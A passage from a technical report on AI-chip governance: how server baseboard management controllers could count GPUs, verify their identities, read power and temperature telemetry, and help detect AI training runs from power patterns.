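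Giving the regulator both keys closes that gap, but the operator would then need the regulator's approval for every urgent security fix, and an attacker who stole the regulator's keys would have a way into many operators' machines. The vendor also has an override that clears the owner's keys when a device comes in for repair. If the override is left on, the vendor can remove the regulator's key. Some devices may let the owner turn it off, but then losing the lock key could make the hardware unusable.

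The first party to install keys on a new device becomes its owner, so a regulator would have to install its keys before the operator receives the server. Hillier and Zhang expect manufacturers to do something similar with systems they ship to "potentially hostile locations".

The AST2600's secure boot doesn't include this scheme. The AST2700 has a built-in security block called Caliptra, which Hillier and Zhang use for their example implementation, so later BMCs could support the scheme. For servers already in use, the realistic choice is between the vendor's keys and the operator's. If the operator holds the keys, the relying party needs attestation to learn that the agent is gone. None of these options stops an operator from physically replacing the BMC.

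### Comparison with software on the host

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence avoids the firmware problem by running on the host. The operator installs it on each GPU server with standard Linux tools, and it streams readings to Nvidia's cloud service. It became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026), and is free to owners of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code and says the agent only reads data and makes no changes to the host's configuration. The company also says the software contains no kill switch. Use of Fleet Intelligence has been optional so far, but Nvidia plans to require it for neoclouds outside the United States.

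A host agent is easier to update than BMC firmware and gets more detailed data, including GPU utilisation, memory errors and the state of the links between GPUs. But it stops when the host is off, and a customer renting the server may be able to remove or modify it. Customers normally have no access to the BMC, so a cloud provider monitoring them has a good reason to run the agent there.

The BMC's advantage is smaller for evidence that the GPU signs. Each day, Fleet Intelligence collects measurements that the GPU has signed, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. An operator who controls the host can block these measurements but can't forge them without the GPU's key, and sending them through the BMC wouldn't change that. This check works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, so Hopper models such as the H100 get monitoring without it. Code on the BMC is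 most useful for jobs a host agent can't do, such as reporting while the host is off and controlling whether the host starts.

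## Counting AI chips from firmware and hardware inventory

All four relying parties would start with a count of AI chips, and a BMC already keeps a hardware inventory that could supply one. Technicians use this inventory to identify failed parts and firmware that needs an update. Whether it is good enough for governance depends on where each entry came from.

### How a BMC learns what is installed

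The BMC builds its inventory by querying the components inside the server:

1. It finds the components on the internal management bus, gives each an MCTP address and requests the kinds of message each supports.
2. For components that support PLDM, it requests a list of the commands they accept, since a component may support only some of PLDM's message types.
3. It reads the inventory data, such as the model and serial number. Descriptor records, which belong to the monitoring type, link each set of data to a physical part.
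4. It uses the firmware-update type to read which firmware version the component is running.
5. It publishes the results as Redfish records.

DMTF's *Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) for FRU Data Specification* (2025) defines the inventory data. A FRU, or field-replaceable unit, is a part that a technician can swap, such as an add-in card. Its general record must include the model, part number, serial number, manufacturer and manufacture date. A version number and an asset tag are optional. One component can report this data for others attached to it, so eight GPUs may send fewer than eight replies.

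Some GPU data comes instead through NSM, Nvidia's own set of messages, which also travels over MCTP. A configuration file for GB200 servers in Google's BMC code uses NSM for the GPU records. The BMC's choice of protocol doesn't affect a Redfish client, but an agent that queries GPUs directly would have to support NSM as well.

Redfish spreads the details of a GPU over several records:

| Redfish resource | What it can hold |
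| --- | --- |
| Processors (under Systems) | The GPU's manufacturer, model, part number, serial number, unique identifier (UUID) and firmware version |
| Assembly (under Chassis) | Model, part number, serial number and production date of the GPU and the board that carries it |
| PCIeDevices (under Systems or Chassis) | Part and serial numbers of devices on the PCIe bus |
| FirmwareInventory (under UpdateService) | Name and version of each piece of firmware |
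| ComponentIntegrity | Certificates and signed measurements from components that support SPDM |

Lenovo's *GET – GPU properties*, for example, documents a processor record for each GPU that includes the GPU's serial number and firmware version. Nvidia's NCX Infra Controller (NICo), software for managing AI servers, reads all five resources and works with several server brands.

Some BMCs can't list a GPU's serial number, Nvidia (2023) warns in its instructions for finding it, and the Assembly record is a relatively new feature. The GPU also has a label with the number and a bar code, and Nvidia's driver can read the number on the host. An inspector could compare the label, the driver's reading and the BMC's record.

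### Self-reported, stored and signed values

A serial number in a Redfish record may come from the component or from the BMC's files, and a client usually can't tell which. Stronger evidence requires the component to prove its identity with a cryptographic key.

Most inventory data is self-reported. Napatech's *PLDM control and discovery* describes a typical case, a network card that keeps its model, part number and serial number in its own memory for the BMC to read. DMTF's specification requires a checksum when the BMC transfers a table of such records, but this only catches transmission errors, since anyone who changes the data can calculate a new checksum. The specification also defines commands for writing inventory data, and a single command might be enough to change the serial number on a part that allows it.

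The BMC also can't tell from MCTP alone what kind of device is answering. Moore points out that MCTP checks only that the device is on the bus. A counterfeit part, a second-hand riser card (a small board that holds expansion cards) or a network card with faulty firmware could exploit this. An operator who had sold some GPUs could keep the chip count up with a cheap device that identifies itself as one or more H100s. The BMC also relies on the lengths and counts in each reply, and Moore found PLDM code that mishandles them, so a malicious component might be able to corrupt the BMC.

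Other values come from the BMC's files. Google's GB200 configuration always lists the manufacturer as "NVIDIA", so that value is no evidence of what is in the slot. The UUID in the same configuration is a placeholder that software fills in for each GPU. A sample record for the processor on Nvidia's BlueField-3 network card gives its serial number as "Unspecified Serial Number". On some servers, the host's boot firmware sends the BMC a hardware list at startup, and the BMC may keep showing a part after someone has removed it.

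SPDM gives much better evidence because the component has to use a private key that it never reveals. Through Redfish, the exchange works like this:

1. The relying party sends the BMC a fresh random number, called a nonce, and requests signed measurements from one component.
2. The BMC passes the nonce to the component.
3. The component signs the nonce together with measurements of its firmware.
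4. The relying party collects the signature and the component's chain of certificates from the BMC.
5. It checks that the chain leads to the manufacturer's root certificate, that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any certificate in the chain, and that the signature covers the nonce it sent.

The nonce stops an operator from replaying an old reply. According to HPE's *iLO and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM)*, clients can omit the nonce on HPE's servers, so a relying party should always supply its own.

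Signatures prevent an operator from overstating its GPU count, but not from understating it. If each GPU has its own key and nobody has extracted any, 9,870 valid signatures from different GPUs mean that at least 9,870 genuine GPUs exist. The operator can still lower the count by unplugging a server or blocking its replies. An export-control authority mainly fears overstatement, since a smuggler wants missing chips to appear present. SPDM does little to prevent concealment, which a treaty inspector has more reason to fear. A signature also doesn't show which server a GPU is in, because a dishonest BMC could forward the nonce to a GPU somewhere else.

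### Which GPUs and servers can prove their identity

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can sign evidence about themselves. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust* announces software that collects this evidence from H100 and Blackwell GPUs for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. The H100 can therefore prove its identity in that setting, even though Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does not check signed measurements from it. But the evidence comes from Nvidia's driver, which Intel notes must run on the same server as the GPU, so this route is in-band and a BMC agent would not control it.

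On some Nvidia GPU boards, out-of-band evidence comes from a separate security chip, called an external root of trust, which controls the flash memory that holds the GPU's firmware. This chip can use SPDM to attest to itself and to the contents of that memory, according to a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*. A relying party using this evidence would be counting security chips rather than GPUs. The total should match the number of GPU boards unless someone has moved the security chips.

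Nvidia's networking hardware is further along. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists SPDM support in the NVLink 6 switch chip, the ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network cards and BlueField-3. On a switch tray, the BMC collects the signed measurements and makes them available through Redfish. Large clusters need many of these parts, so a surplus of network cards could hint at undeclared GPUs. The certificates for the security chips on these trays lead back to Nvidia, which supports no other issuer. A relying party that doesn't trust Nvidia, such as a treaty inspector from a rival state, would need another check.

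HPE servers support SPDM from iLO 6 firmware version 1.10 onward. This support covers PCIe cards and storage drives attached directly to the processor. HPE doesn't mention GPUs by name, although many GPUs come as PCIe cards. The feature is off by default because HPE doesn't expect every component to support it, and the list of components is empty while it is off. A relying party that receives an empty list should check this setting before concluding that the server has no such components. *Redfish SPDM Attestation Support* (Sun, 2023) proposed a common way to offer SPDM evidence through OpenBMC's web server.

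A relying party can't yet assume that a BMC will return a signed identity for every GPU in a mixed fleet. For many servers, it would have to use self-reported serial numbers or combine the BMC's inventory with evidence from the driver.

### Reconciling a declaration of 10,000 GPUs

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, with eight in each. The BMCs report 9,870, so 130 are missing from the count. The operator's records show that 90 are away for repair, which leaves 40 unexplained.

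The relying party should compare individual serial numbers before accepting these totals. If 15 of the 9,870 reported GPUs are not on the declared list, then 145 declared GPUs are missing and the unexplained number rises to 55. The 15 extra GPUs also need an explanation. Data-centre software already makes this kind of comparison. For example, Nvidia's *Validate Racks* describes a report that lists missing, extra and changed components.

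The 90 repairs need evidence too, since a false repair record is an easy way to hide a sale. The repair centre can confirm which serial numbers it received and when. If it sends back a different GPU, the register should retire the old number and add the new one.

The likely cause depends on how the remaining 40 missing GPUs are distributed. Five eight-GPU servers that don't respond would account for all of them, and might have a common cause, such as a failed network switch. If 40 servers each report seven GPUs, the cause is more likely to be scattered hardware faults or someone removing GPUs one at a time. Serial numbers may also reveal problems that don't show up in the total.

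| What the records show | Innocent explanation | Suspicious explanation | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A server doesn't respond | No mains power, a network fault, a changed password or a failed BMC | Someone has moved or sold the server | Test the connection and password, then have someone find the server |
| A server reports fewer than eight GPUs | A GPU has failed, or the host is off | Someone has removed a GPU and may be using it elsewhere | Switch the host on and query again, compare with the driver's list, then open the case |
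| Two GPUs have the same serial number | A data-entry or firmware error | Someone has copied a real number onto a substitute | Request signed identities, or read both labels |
| A GPU's serial number is not on the declared list | A repair centre sent a replacement | The operator has installed an undeclared GPU | Check the manufacturer's sales and repair records |
| The serial number is blank or a placeholder | The BMC can't read it | Someone is concealing a substitution | Read the number through the driver or from the label |

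Operators routinely run the first of these checks. When a new server fails to appear, Nvidia's *Host Ingestion Failures* tells them to check that the BMC is reachable and its password is available, then check the logs. Microsoft says that an unexpected server model indicates the wrong server in the slot or a cabling mix-up. Ordinary faults would probably account for most of the 40, but the relying party should still set a deadline for explaining each one.

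A gap of 40 GPUs matters more if other sites have similar gaps. If the GPUs are H100s, their combined processing performance is about 632,000 TPP, or 5% of the threshold in the November export rule. Twenty sites with the same gap would together be missing 800 H100s, enough to exceed the threshold.

### Where a count can go wrong

The BMC runs on standby power but the GPUs normally don't, so when the host is off, the BMC may report old values or none. Broadcom, for instance, expects PLDM on its Emulex adapters to work only at full power. A collector should therefore record whether the host was on at each reading. Spare GPUs on a shelf aren't connected to a BMC, so someone would have to scan their labels or install them in a server from time to time.

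Nvidia's HGX systems often carry eight GPUs on one baseboard, so a repair that replaces the whole assembly can change eight serial numbers at once. Replacing a motherboard can make an old server look new, because NICo derives a machine's identity partly from the system's serial number. A register organised by server would then show one machine disappearing and another arriving with the same GPUs. It would be better to give each GPU its own entry and record the server as its current location.

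Serial numbers aren't always unique across records. In Nvidia's sample output, an HGX baseboard and a GPU have the same serial number. This is probably a shortcut in the documentation, but software that counted distinct serial numbers would count them as one item. Combining the manufacturer, part number, serial number and UUID would make accidental matches much less likely.

Manufacturers also differ in what they report and where. Supermicro lists PCIe devices under the chassis, while others link to them from the system record. Nvidia's DGX H100 omits network adapters' serial numbers from its host Redfish records, so Nvidia's *Updating Expected Hosts Manifest* tells operators to record its BlueField cards' serial numbers separately. A missing field may mean only that the BMC doesn't support it. The collector needs a list of the fields each model and firmware version normally supplies, so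 that it can detect when a GPU stops reporting its serial number.

The reference list can be wrong as well. Nvidia's *SKU Validation* explains how NICo compares a server with an expected configuration. NICo checks the GPUs' model, memory and number but not their serial numbers, so it wouldn't detect one H100 being swapped for another. The check runs when a server first arrives and again after each customer leaves, so if someone removes a GPU during a long rental, NICo could miss it until the rental ends. An administrator can also switch the check off, or generate the expected configuration from the server itself.

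These choices suit a provider that wants working machines, but a governance register needs a reference list that the operator didn't write. Manufacturers could supply one. Nvidia's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* for GB200 racks includes obtaining an inventory file from the factory.

A relying party could also test whether a GPU performs like the model it reports. NICo tests the hardware as well as checking the inventory. A cheaper GPU with a false label would probably be too slow, or have too little memory, to pass a test designed for an H100. The operator would have to take the server out of service during the test, so a relying party would probably test only a sample.

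### What the register can and cannot show

A register built from these records could list each declared GPU's model, serial number, firmware version and last known server. It would be good at detecting lost equipment, poor record-keeping and operators who remove GPUs without faking their replies. If the identities were signed, the register could also establish a minimum number of genuine chips.

Firmware versions would show which GPUs lack a security fix. The register should keep a history of these versions, because firmware can be downgraded. On Nvidia's switches, for example, the BMC's update command ignores version checks and will install older firmware.

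But the register can't include chips in servers that nobody declared. A hidden server probably has a BMC too, but the relying party doesn't have its network address or password. Scher and Thiergart therefore favour tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres. They would first locate the chips, either by monitoring the factories or through declarations and inspections, and then keep monitoring them. BMC reports could help with the later monitoring, but they couldn't supply the initial list of chips.

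Suppose the manufacturer's records show that the operator in the example bought 12,000 GPUs, not 10,000. The extra 2,000 matter far more than the 40, and no BMC at the declared site would reveal them. Sales records for one company could also miss GPUs it bought second-hand or through a shell company. To catch those, the relying party would have to account for every chip that left the factory, whoever bought it.

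## Reading GPU telemetry through the BMC

An inventory lists the GPUs in a server but doesn't show whether they are working. To learn that, a relying party needs telemetry (regular readings of quantities such as power and temperature). Power is a good reading to trace from the chip to an outside client because Nvidia documents it for every recent DGX server model.

### From the GPU to a Redfish reply

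OpenBMC's code for reading Nvidia GPUs is public and shows the basic path:

1. The BMC sends the GPU an MCTP message requesting its current power draw. The message includes an averaging interval in seconds, which OpenBMC sets to zero to select the default.
2. The GPU replies with a whole number of milliwatts.
3. The BMC divides this by 1,000 and publishes the result in watts on D-Bus.
4. When a client sends a Redfish request, the BMC's web server copies the value into its reply.

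In *nvidia-gpu*, Aghera tested these steps on a GB200 system and got a GPU power reading of 27.181 watts. The reply also contained the sensor's range, its units and a health status of "OK", but no timestamp, so a client cannot determine when the BMC took the reading.

Servers with eight GPUs often have a second management controller on the GPU board. Cisco (2026) describes one such server, the UCS C880A M8, which uses Nvidia B300 GPUs. Its Redfish service lists Cisco's BMC and a separate HGX BMC for the GPU board, each with its own logs. Clients connect to Cisco's BMC, which also provides the GPU board's records. Some designs omit the second controller, and AMI supports Nvidia platforms with and without it. When a server has both controllers, a relying party depends on the firmware of both for an accurate reading.

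Nvidia's own program, *nsmd*, finds the devices on a board, gathers their telemetry and publishes it on D-Bus.

Redfish records vary even among Nvidia's own servers. According to Nvidia's *Redfish API*, the DGX H100 and H200 put the average power of all eight GPUs into one metric report, along with their power limits and the number of GPUs available. The DGX B200 has a separate record for each GPU, with its instantaneous power, total energy use, temperature and power limits. The GB200 version uses the same kind of record for its four GPUs and adds readings for each processor module. A collector that covers both generations needs code for both formats and has to label average and instantaneous power differently.

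### What the BMC can and cannot see

The table below lists the quantities in Nvidia's documentation for DGX servers and in OpenBMC's change history up to January 2026. A particular server may offer more or fewer.

| Quantity | Unit | Where it appears | Meaning of the value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU power | Watts | DGX H100 and H200 | Average over an interval |
| GPU power | Watts | DGX B200 and GB200 | Instantaneous reading |
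| GPU energy | Joules and kilowatt-hours | DGX B200 and GB200 | Running total |
| Peak GPU power | Watts | OpenBMC | Highest power recorded |
| GPU temperature | Degrees Celsius | DGX B200 and GB200; OpenBMC | Current temperature |
| Thermal headroom | Degrees Celsius | OpenBMC | Distance from the temperature at which the GPU slows down |
| GPU voltage | Volts | OpenBMC | Current voltage |
| Clock speed | Megahertz | OpenBMC | Default boost speed, not the current speed |
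| Network traffic | Bytes and frames | OpenBMC, for Nvidia network cards | Totals sent and received by each port |
| Link errors | Counts | OpenBMC, for Nvidia network cards | Errors on Ethernet ports and PCIe links |

The energy total is probably the most useful of these for governance. If a collector reads it twice, an hour apart, and finds an increase of 2.52 million joules, the GPU averaged 700 watts over that hour, however much its power draw varied between the readings. The DGX H100's documented metrics include energy totals for its processors and memory but not for its GPUs, so a collector has to estimate GPU energy from power readings.

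Collectors should also check that the energy readings in joules and kilowatt-hours agree. Nvidia's sample reply for the B200 lists 12,345.67 joules and 1.234 kilowatt-hours for the same GPU, although 1.234 kilowatt-hours is about 4.4 million joules. The numbers are presumably placeholders, but a mismatch like this in real data would indicate a fault.

Peak power readings are of limited use because OpenBMC's web server cannot reset them, so a reading may stay high for months after one burst of heavy work. In the developers' test output, the recorded time of the peak was also zero.

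The BMC only partly shows throttling, when a GPU slows down to limit its heat or power. Cisco lists "thermal-limit and throttling indicators" among its server's sensors, and OpenBMC reports the thermal headroom. Software on the host can give the reason for throttling. For example, Dell shows a log from Nvidia's host tool that lists each possible cause on a separate line, including a power cap set by software.

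GPU memory errors don't appear in either list, though Cisco's server keeps a log of GPU board events that may record serious faults. A host agent such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a better source for memory errors.

Utilisation, the share of time a GPU is busy, and more detailed counters normally come from the driver on the host. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) lists the detailed counters that Nvidia has offered since its Hopper generation. Among other things, they measure how fully a GPU's processing units are occupied, how much of the work uses the matrix circuits common in AI, which number formats it uses, and how much data crosses NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

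Some of these detailed counters may be available out-of-band too. *Reverted sensor management by removing GPM sensors and updating logic*, a code change by Iwaneczko, shows that nsmd has handled sensors from this group, which Nvidia calls GPM. The change removed their special treatment and polled sensors in rotation instead. Which GPM readings reach a Redfish client probably depends on the server and firmware version. Nvidia has a full telemetry catalogue and an out-of-band specification for its eight-GPU Hopper boards, but its *Collateral References* identifies them only by document numbers on its NVOnline portal. A regulator would probably have to obtain both from Nvidia before deciding what an agent should collect.

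None of the readings in the table includes a program's name, a model's code or the data the model processes. Network counters count bytes but do not record their content. This suits the privacy requirements of an export-control authority or treaty inspector, although power readings can still reveal something about the type of work.

### Other vendors

AMD's eight-GPU boards have a similar layout to Nvidia's. ServeTheHome's *This is the AMD SMC for its Instinct UBB* shows a small management controller card that plugs into the board for AMD's MI300X and MI325X GPUs. An agent would still need AMD's own record names and message formats to read the GPUs' telemetry.

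AMD describes the full path more clearly for its Alveo accelerators, which are programmable cards, not GPUs. According to AMD's *Introduction* to managing them, a satellite controller on the card collects the sensor readings and sends them to the server's BMC over I2C or the closely related SMBus. The host gets its readings over PCIe from another controller on the card, which gets them from the same satellite controller. Comparing the host's in-band readings with the BMC's out-of-band readings could therefore reveal a transmission fault, but not false readings from the satellite controller.

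The server manufacturer also affects what a client can read. Lenovo offers its GPU power record only for Nvidia GPUs in servers with AMD processors. On HPE's ProLiant Compute XD685, the GPU temperatures reported over both Redfish and IPMI were wrong, according to an HPE advisory reposted by BugZero. HPE planned a fix and recommended using Nvidia's host software in the meantime. A regulator would need to test each combination of server, GPU and firmware before setting a common threshold across manufacturers.

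A shared standard could reduce this work. The Open Compute Project's *OCP GPU Accelerator Management Interfaces* specifies how accelerators should use MCTP, PLDM and SPDM, and how boards carrying several of them should use Redfish. According to OpenBMC's *nvidia-gpu*, Nvidia's messages to its GPUs extend this specification, so support for the standard alone may not be enough to read every Nvidia sensor.

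### Polling, subscriptions and IPMI

With polling, the client requests the current values at regular intervals. Cisco suggests starting with an interval of 30 to 60 seconds for sensors and 10 to 60 minutes for the firmware inventory. Its server has 324 sensors on the main chassis, and its example script requests each one separately, so reading them all every 30 seconds would take almost 11 requests a second. An agent that needs only GPU readings can skip most of these sensors.

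The BMC polls the devices inside the server on its own schedule, and OpenBMC lets the manufacturer set the rate. A client that polls more often than the BMC does will receive some values twice. The DGX B200 returns sensors in pages of 75, according to Nvidia's *Redfish APIs Support*, so a client that stops after the first page would miss the rest.

A metric report returns many readings in one reply, which reduces the number of requests needed. Some BMCs can also calculate an average, minimum, maximum or sum for the report. But Cisco's server supports only five metric reports and produces them at most once every ten minutes. Cisco recommends its ordinary sensor records for near-live monitoring.

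A subscription lets the BMC send data without waiting for a request. The client can keep a connection open to receive a stream of events, or give the BMC an address to send them to. Some servers require a paid licence for streaming telemetry. Subscriptions work well for reporting sudden changes, such as a temperature crossing a limit, but are weaker as the only evidence that nothing has happened on a server, because an administrator can delete a subscription with one request. The relying party then receives nothing, just as it would if there were no events to report.

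A relying party could subscribe to urgent events and poll occasionally to confirm that the BMC still responds. It could also send test events, which Cisco's server supports, to check that the subscription works. The sender chooses the content of a test event, including its severity and apparent origin, so an event on its own is weak evidence that something happened.

IPMI gives less precise readings than Redfish. In OpenBMC, both use the same sensor values, according to the documentation alongside Aghera's change, but IPMI's standard command returns each reading as a single byte, which allows only 256 values. OpenBMC gives its GPU power sensor a range of 0 to 5,000 watts, so each step would be about 20 watts, and a GPU drawing 27 watts would appear to draw about 20. IPMI is also slower for many readings because the client normally requests one sensor at a time. Ten readings from each of eight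 GPUs would take 80 requests. IPMI is adequate for checking whether a GPU is idle or busy on an older server, but Redfish is better where available.

### When the host has no driver

In-band telemetry depends on the GPU's driver. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* describes cluster-monitoring software that collects Nvidia and AMD readings from the driver every ten seconds by default. These readings are unavailable if the driver isn't installed or has crashed.

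Readings taken through the GPU driver can stop when a cloud provider uses passthrough, which gives a customer's virtual machine direct control of a GPU. The driver then runs inside the virtual machine, where the provider's software normally cannot reach it. AMD has a separate management library for GPUs shared by several virtual machines, but it still requires a driver on the host.

The BMC's route to the GPU avoids this problem. In OpenBMC's code, the BMC requests power readings directly from the GPU over MCTP, without involving the host's driver. Power and temperature readings should therefore continue during passthrough and while the host has no driver, as long as the GPU has power.

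Other readings may be unavailable without the GPU driver. For instance, OpenBMC can request the driver's version from the GPU, but with no driver loaded the GPU has no version to report. Utilisation and the detailed counters may also require the driver to have started the GPU properly. A relying party could test a server by recording every reading with the driver running, then with the driver removed, and then with the GPU assigned to a virtual machine.

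### How much data one server produces

Suppose an agent takes ten readings a second from each of eight GPUs, one for each of ten metrics. If it stores each reading in 16 bytes, half for the time and half for the value, a day's data comes to:

8 GPUs × 10 metrics × 16 bytes × 86,400 seconds = 110,592,000 bytes

This telemetry comes to about 110 MB a day, twice the earlier estimate, which left out the timestamps. The BMC's flash can't hold that much, so the BMC has to send the data elsewhere or summarise it.

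The network can easily carry 110 MB a day per server, which is only about 10 kilobits a second. The 1,250 servers in the earlier example would produce about 138 GB a day, which a relying party could also store easily. The format matters more, because Aghera's Redfish reply uses roughly 400 bytes for one power reading. Sending every reading that way would raise the total to about 2.8 GB a day per server and require the BMC to answer 80 requests a second. An agent on the BMC could avoid most of this overhead by reading values from D-Bus and sending them in compact batches.

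The agent could reduce the volume much further by summarizing each metric every minute as a timestamp, average, minimum, maximum and number of readings. At eight bytes per value, a server would produce about 4.6 MB a day. The agent could also keep the last hour of full readings in memory, which would take about the same amount of space. The relying party could request these readings after an unusual event, but a power cut would erase them.

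Devices could also store high-frequency readings themselves. Arm describes a design in which the BMC uses PLDM to fetch files of dense telemetry from a component and forwards them for analysis elsewhere. The BMC doesn't need to interpret the files, so its slow processor matters less. The relying party would need to know the file format, and the component would have to support PLDM file transfer.

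### Missing samples, clock errors and averages

A missing sample may appear as a gap or as a normal reading. When a request for GPU power fails, the OpenBMC code described above logs an error and leaves the previous value in place. A Redfish client could then receive the old value without any indication in the reading of how old it is.

Aghera fixed a similar problem in June 2025. OpenBMC publishes a new reading only if it differs from the old one by more than a ten-thousandth of the sensor's range. The code had set the top of the range at about 4.3 million watts, so the BMC did not publish changes smaller than 429.5 watts. A GPU's power draw could have risen from idle to more than 400 watts without changing the published reading. Aghera lowered the top of the range to 5,000 watts, which cut the threshold to half a watt.

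A GPU power reading that never changes is suspicious. Even at low power, two successive readings in Aghera's test differed, at 27.705 and 27.465 watts. If a GPU's power reading stays the same to three decimal places for an hour, the collector should check whether its temperature and energy total are still changing. If the energy total keeps rising while the power reading stays the same, that would suggest a fault in the power reading.

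Readings can also end up under the wrong name. In October 2025, OpenBMC's developers fixed a fault in how the BMC matched replies to requests, which had caused incorrect sensor readings and sometimes crashes. If several unrelated readings jump at once, this kind of error might be the cause.

Cisco advises treating stale data, timeouts and unreachable servers as "Unknown", not "OK". A governance agent should do the same and never record a missing power reading as zero, since that would make a busy GPU look idle. If a GPU ran at 700 watts all day but the collector lost 10% of its samples, filling the gaps with zeros would lower its apparent average to 630 watts.

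Clock errors also distort the record. If the BMC's clock jumps forward, the data shows a gap that never happened, and if it jumps back, two sets of readings can have the same times. A slow clock makes power look too high when a collector calculates it from energy. For example, if the clock advances only 59 minutes in an hour, the calculated power will be about 1.7% too high.

On Cisco's server, Redfish shows whether the BMC has a time server configured but not whether its clock is synchronised. Cisco recommends comparing the BMC's time with a trusted clock. An administrator can set the BMC's time directly, so a relying party should record when each report arrives as well as the report's own timestamp. On servers with a second controller on the GPU board, the relying party should check that controller's clock too.

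Averaging hides short changes. If a GPU switches between 100 and 700 watts every half second, a one-second average gives a steady 400 watts. Instantaneous readings can also mislead if the work repeats in step with the polling. A GPU that repeatedly runs at 700 watts for 20 seconds and then at 100 watts for 10 seconds averages 500 watts, but a client polling every 30 seconds could read either 700 or 100 watts every time, depending on when it started. Polling at slightly irregular intervals would reveal the variation, and on servers that report an energy total, that total would give the correct average.

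## Inferring AI training from power and utilisation data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that cloud providers could probably determine whether a customer's workload is AI training, and how much computation it uses, without seeing code or data. Later experiments suggest that detecting training is feasible when nobody is hiding anything, but power readings give only a rough estimate of the computation used.

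### What a training run looks like

A large training run repeats the same cycle, called an iteration, for days to months. In each iteration, every GPU processes its share of a batch of data, and then the GPUs exchange results and update the model. They draw a lot of power while computing and less while exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses figures based on published measurements: about one iteration a second, with computation taking 55–80% of each iteration and power falling by roughly 30% during the exchange.

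The power draw of servers on the same training run rises and falls together because each iteration has to wait for the slowest GPU. If 100 servers each swing by one kilowatt, their total swings by 100 kilowatts when they move in step, but typically by only about 10 when they move independently.

Training runs also save checkpoints, copies of the model that let a run resume after a failure. If the GPUs wait for the save to finish, power draw dips across all the servers at once.

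| Workload | Power over a day | Power over a few seconds | Relation between servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large training run | High and steady, with dips for checkpoints and failures | Regular cycle, about once a second | Servers move together |
| Inference serving | Follows user demand | Irregular, since requests start and finish at different times | Mostly independent |
| Scientific computing | High while a job lasts | Varies; some simulations repeat a cycle | Servers on the same job often move together |
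| Idle cluster | Low | Nearly flat | No shared pattern |

Scientific computing is the hardest of these to tell apart from training. Ansari says power readings alone can't distinguish training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. Some inference is also regular, for example when a company runs a model over a large stored dataset instead of answering users.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

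Ansari, citing Heim and colleagues, reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy. The experiments behind that number measured something else.

The data came from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster with two Nvidia V100 GPUs in each GPU server. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released labelled records of 3,430 jobs. They recorded seven GPU measures: processor and memory utilisation, free and used memory, two temperatures and power. Each sample covered about 60 seconds, with nine readings a second for each measure.

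The task was to identify which of 26 neural networks a job was training. The best baseline using random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, reached 93% accuracy with a minute of data from the middle of each job. The same method reached 82% with the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs look alike at the start because they are still loading and preparing data.

Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, then raised the accuracy above 95%. They divided each job's whole record into windows and gave the classifier the average or the spread of the readings in each window. But every labelled job was deep-learning training. The classifier wasn't tested on a weather simulation or an idle GPU, so the 95% figure doesn't measure false alarms. The researchers also split the data by GPU, not by job,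 so GPUs from the same job could appear in both the training and test sets, which probably made the test easier.

### Experiments from 2026

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether GPU telemetry can reveal hidden training. They made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, covering training, inference and other work such as physics simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Nvidia's management software on the host supplied nine readings every second. They calculated 166 features from each 30-second window of readings, including how much power varied, whether it repeated at regular intervals and whether memory use kept growing.

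Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It found 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Its accuracy was above 99% when the researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth. They used at most eight GPUs at a time, though, and did not test inference serving with many simultaneous users.

A BMC normally gets only two of those nine readings, power and temperature, so the 98.2% figure does not apply to it. A simple rule would not compensate for the missing readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared 286 inference and other non-training configurations with the ratio of computation to memory traffic typical of training, and 35% fell within the training range. The classifier needed data on how the readings changed over time.

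Power readings alone can be enough to identify AI training if they are taken at a very high rate. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the GPU updated the model's weights, probably because memory speed limits that step.

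Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, but a BMC takes readings far more slowly than that. The probe cannot detect changes slower than 34 cycles a second, while a BMC taking ten readings a second can track changes of at most five cycles a second, so the experiment used frequencies that a BMC does not record.

The method that Kimpson and colleagues developed is closer to what a BMC might manage, because it looks for the one-second cycle. They simulated the power of a data centre whose main job was either training or inference, with several smaller training jobs in the background. The method has three steps:

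1. Divide a five-minute power record into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out from the others.
3. Find the path through the frames that stays on a strong frequency without jumping around, and raise an alarm if its score passes a threshold.

The third step allows for real runs speeding up and slowing down. A simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency caught 98% of training when the cycle was perfectly steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The tracking method caught at least 96% at every level of drift, with 1% false alarms. These results come from simulation. The training half of the simulation rests on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real traces.

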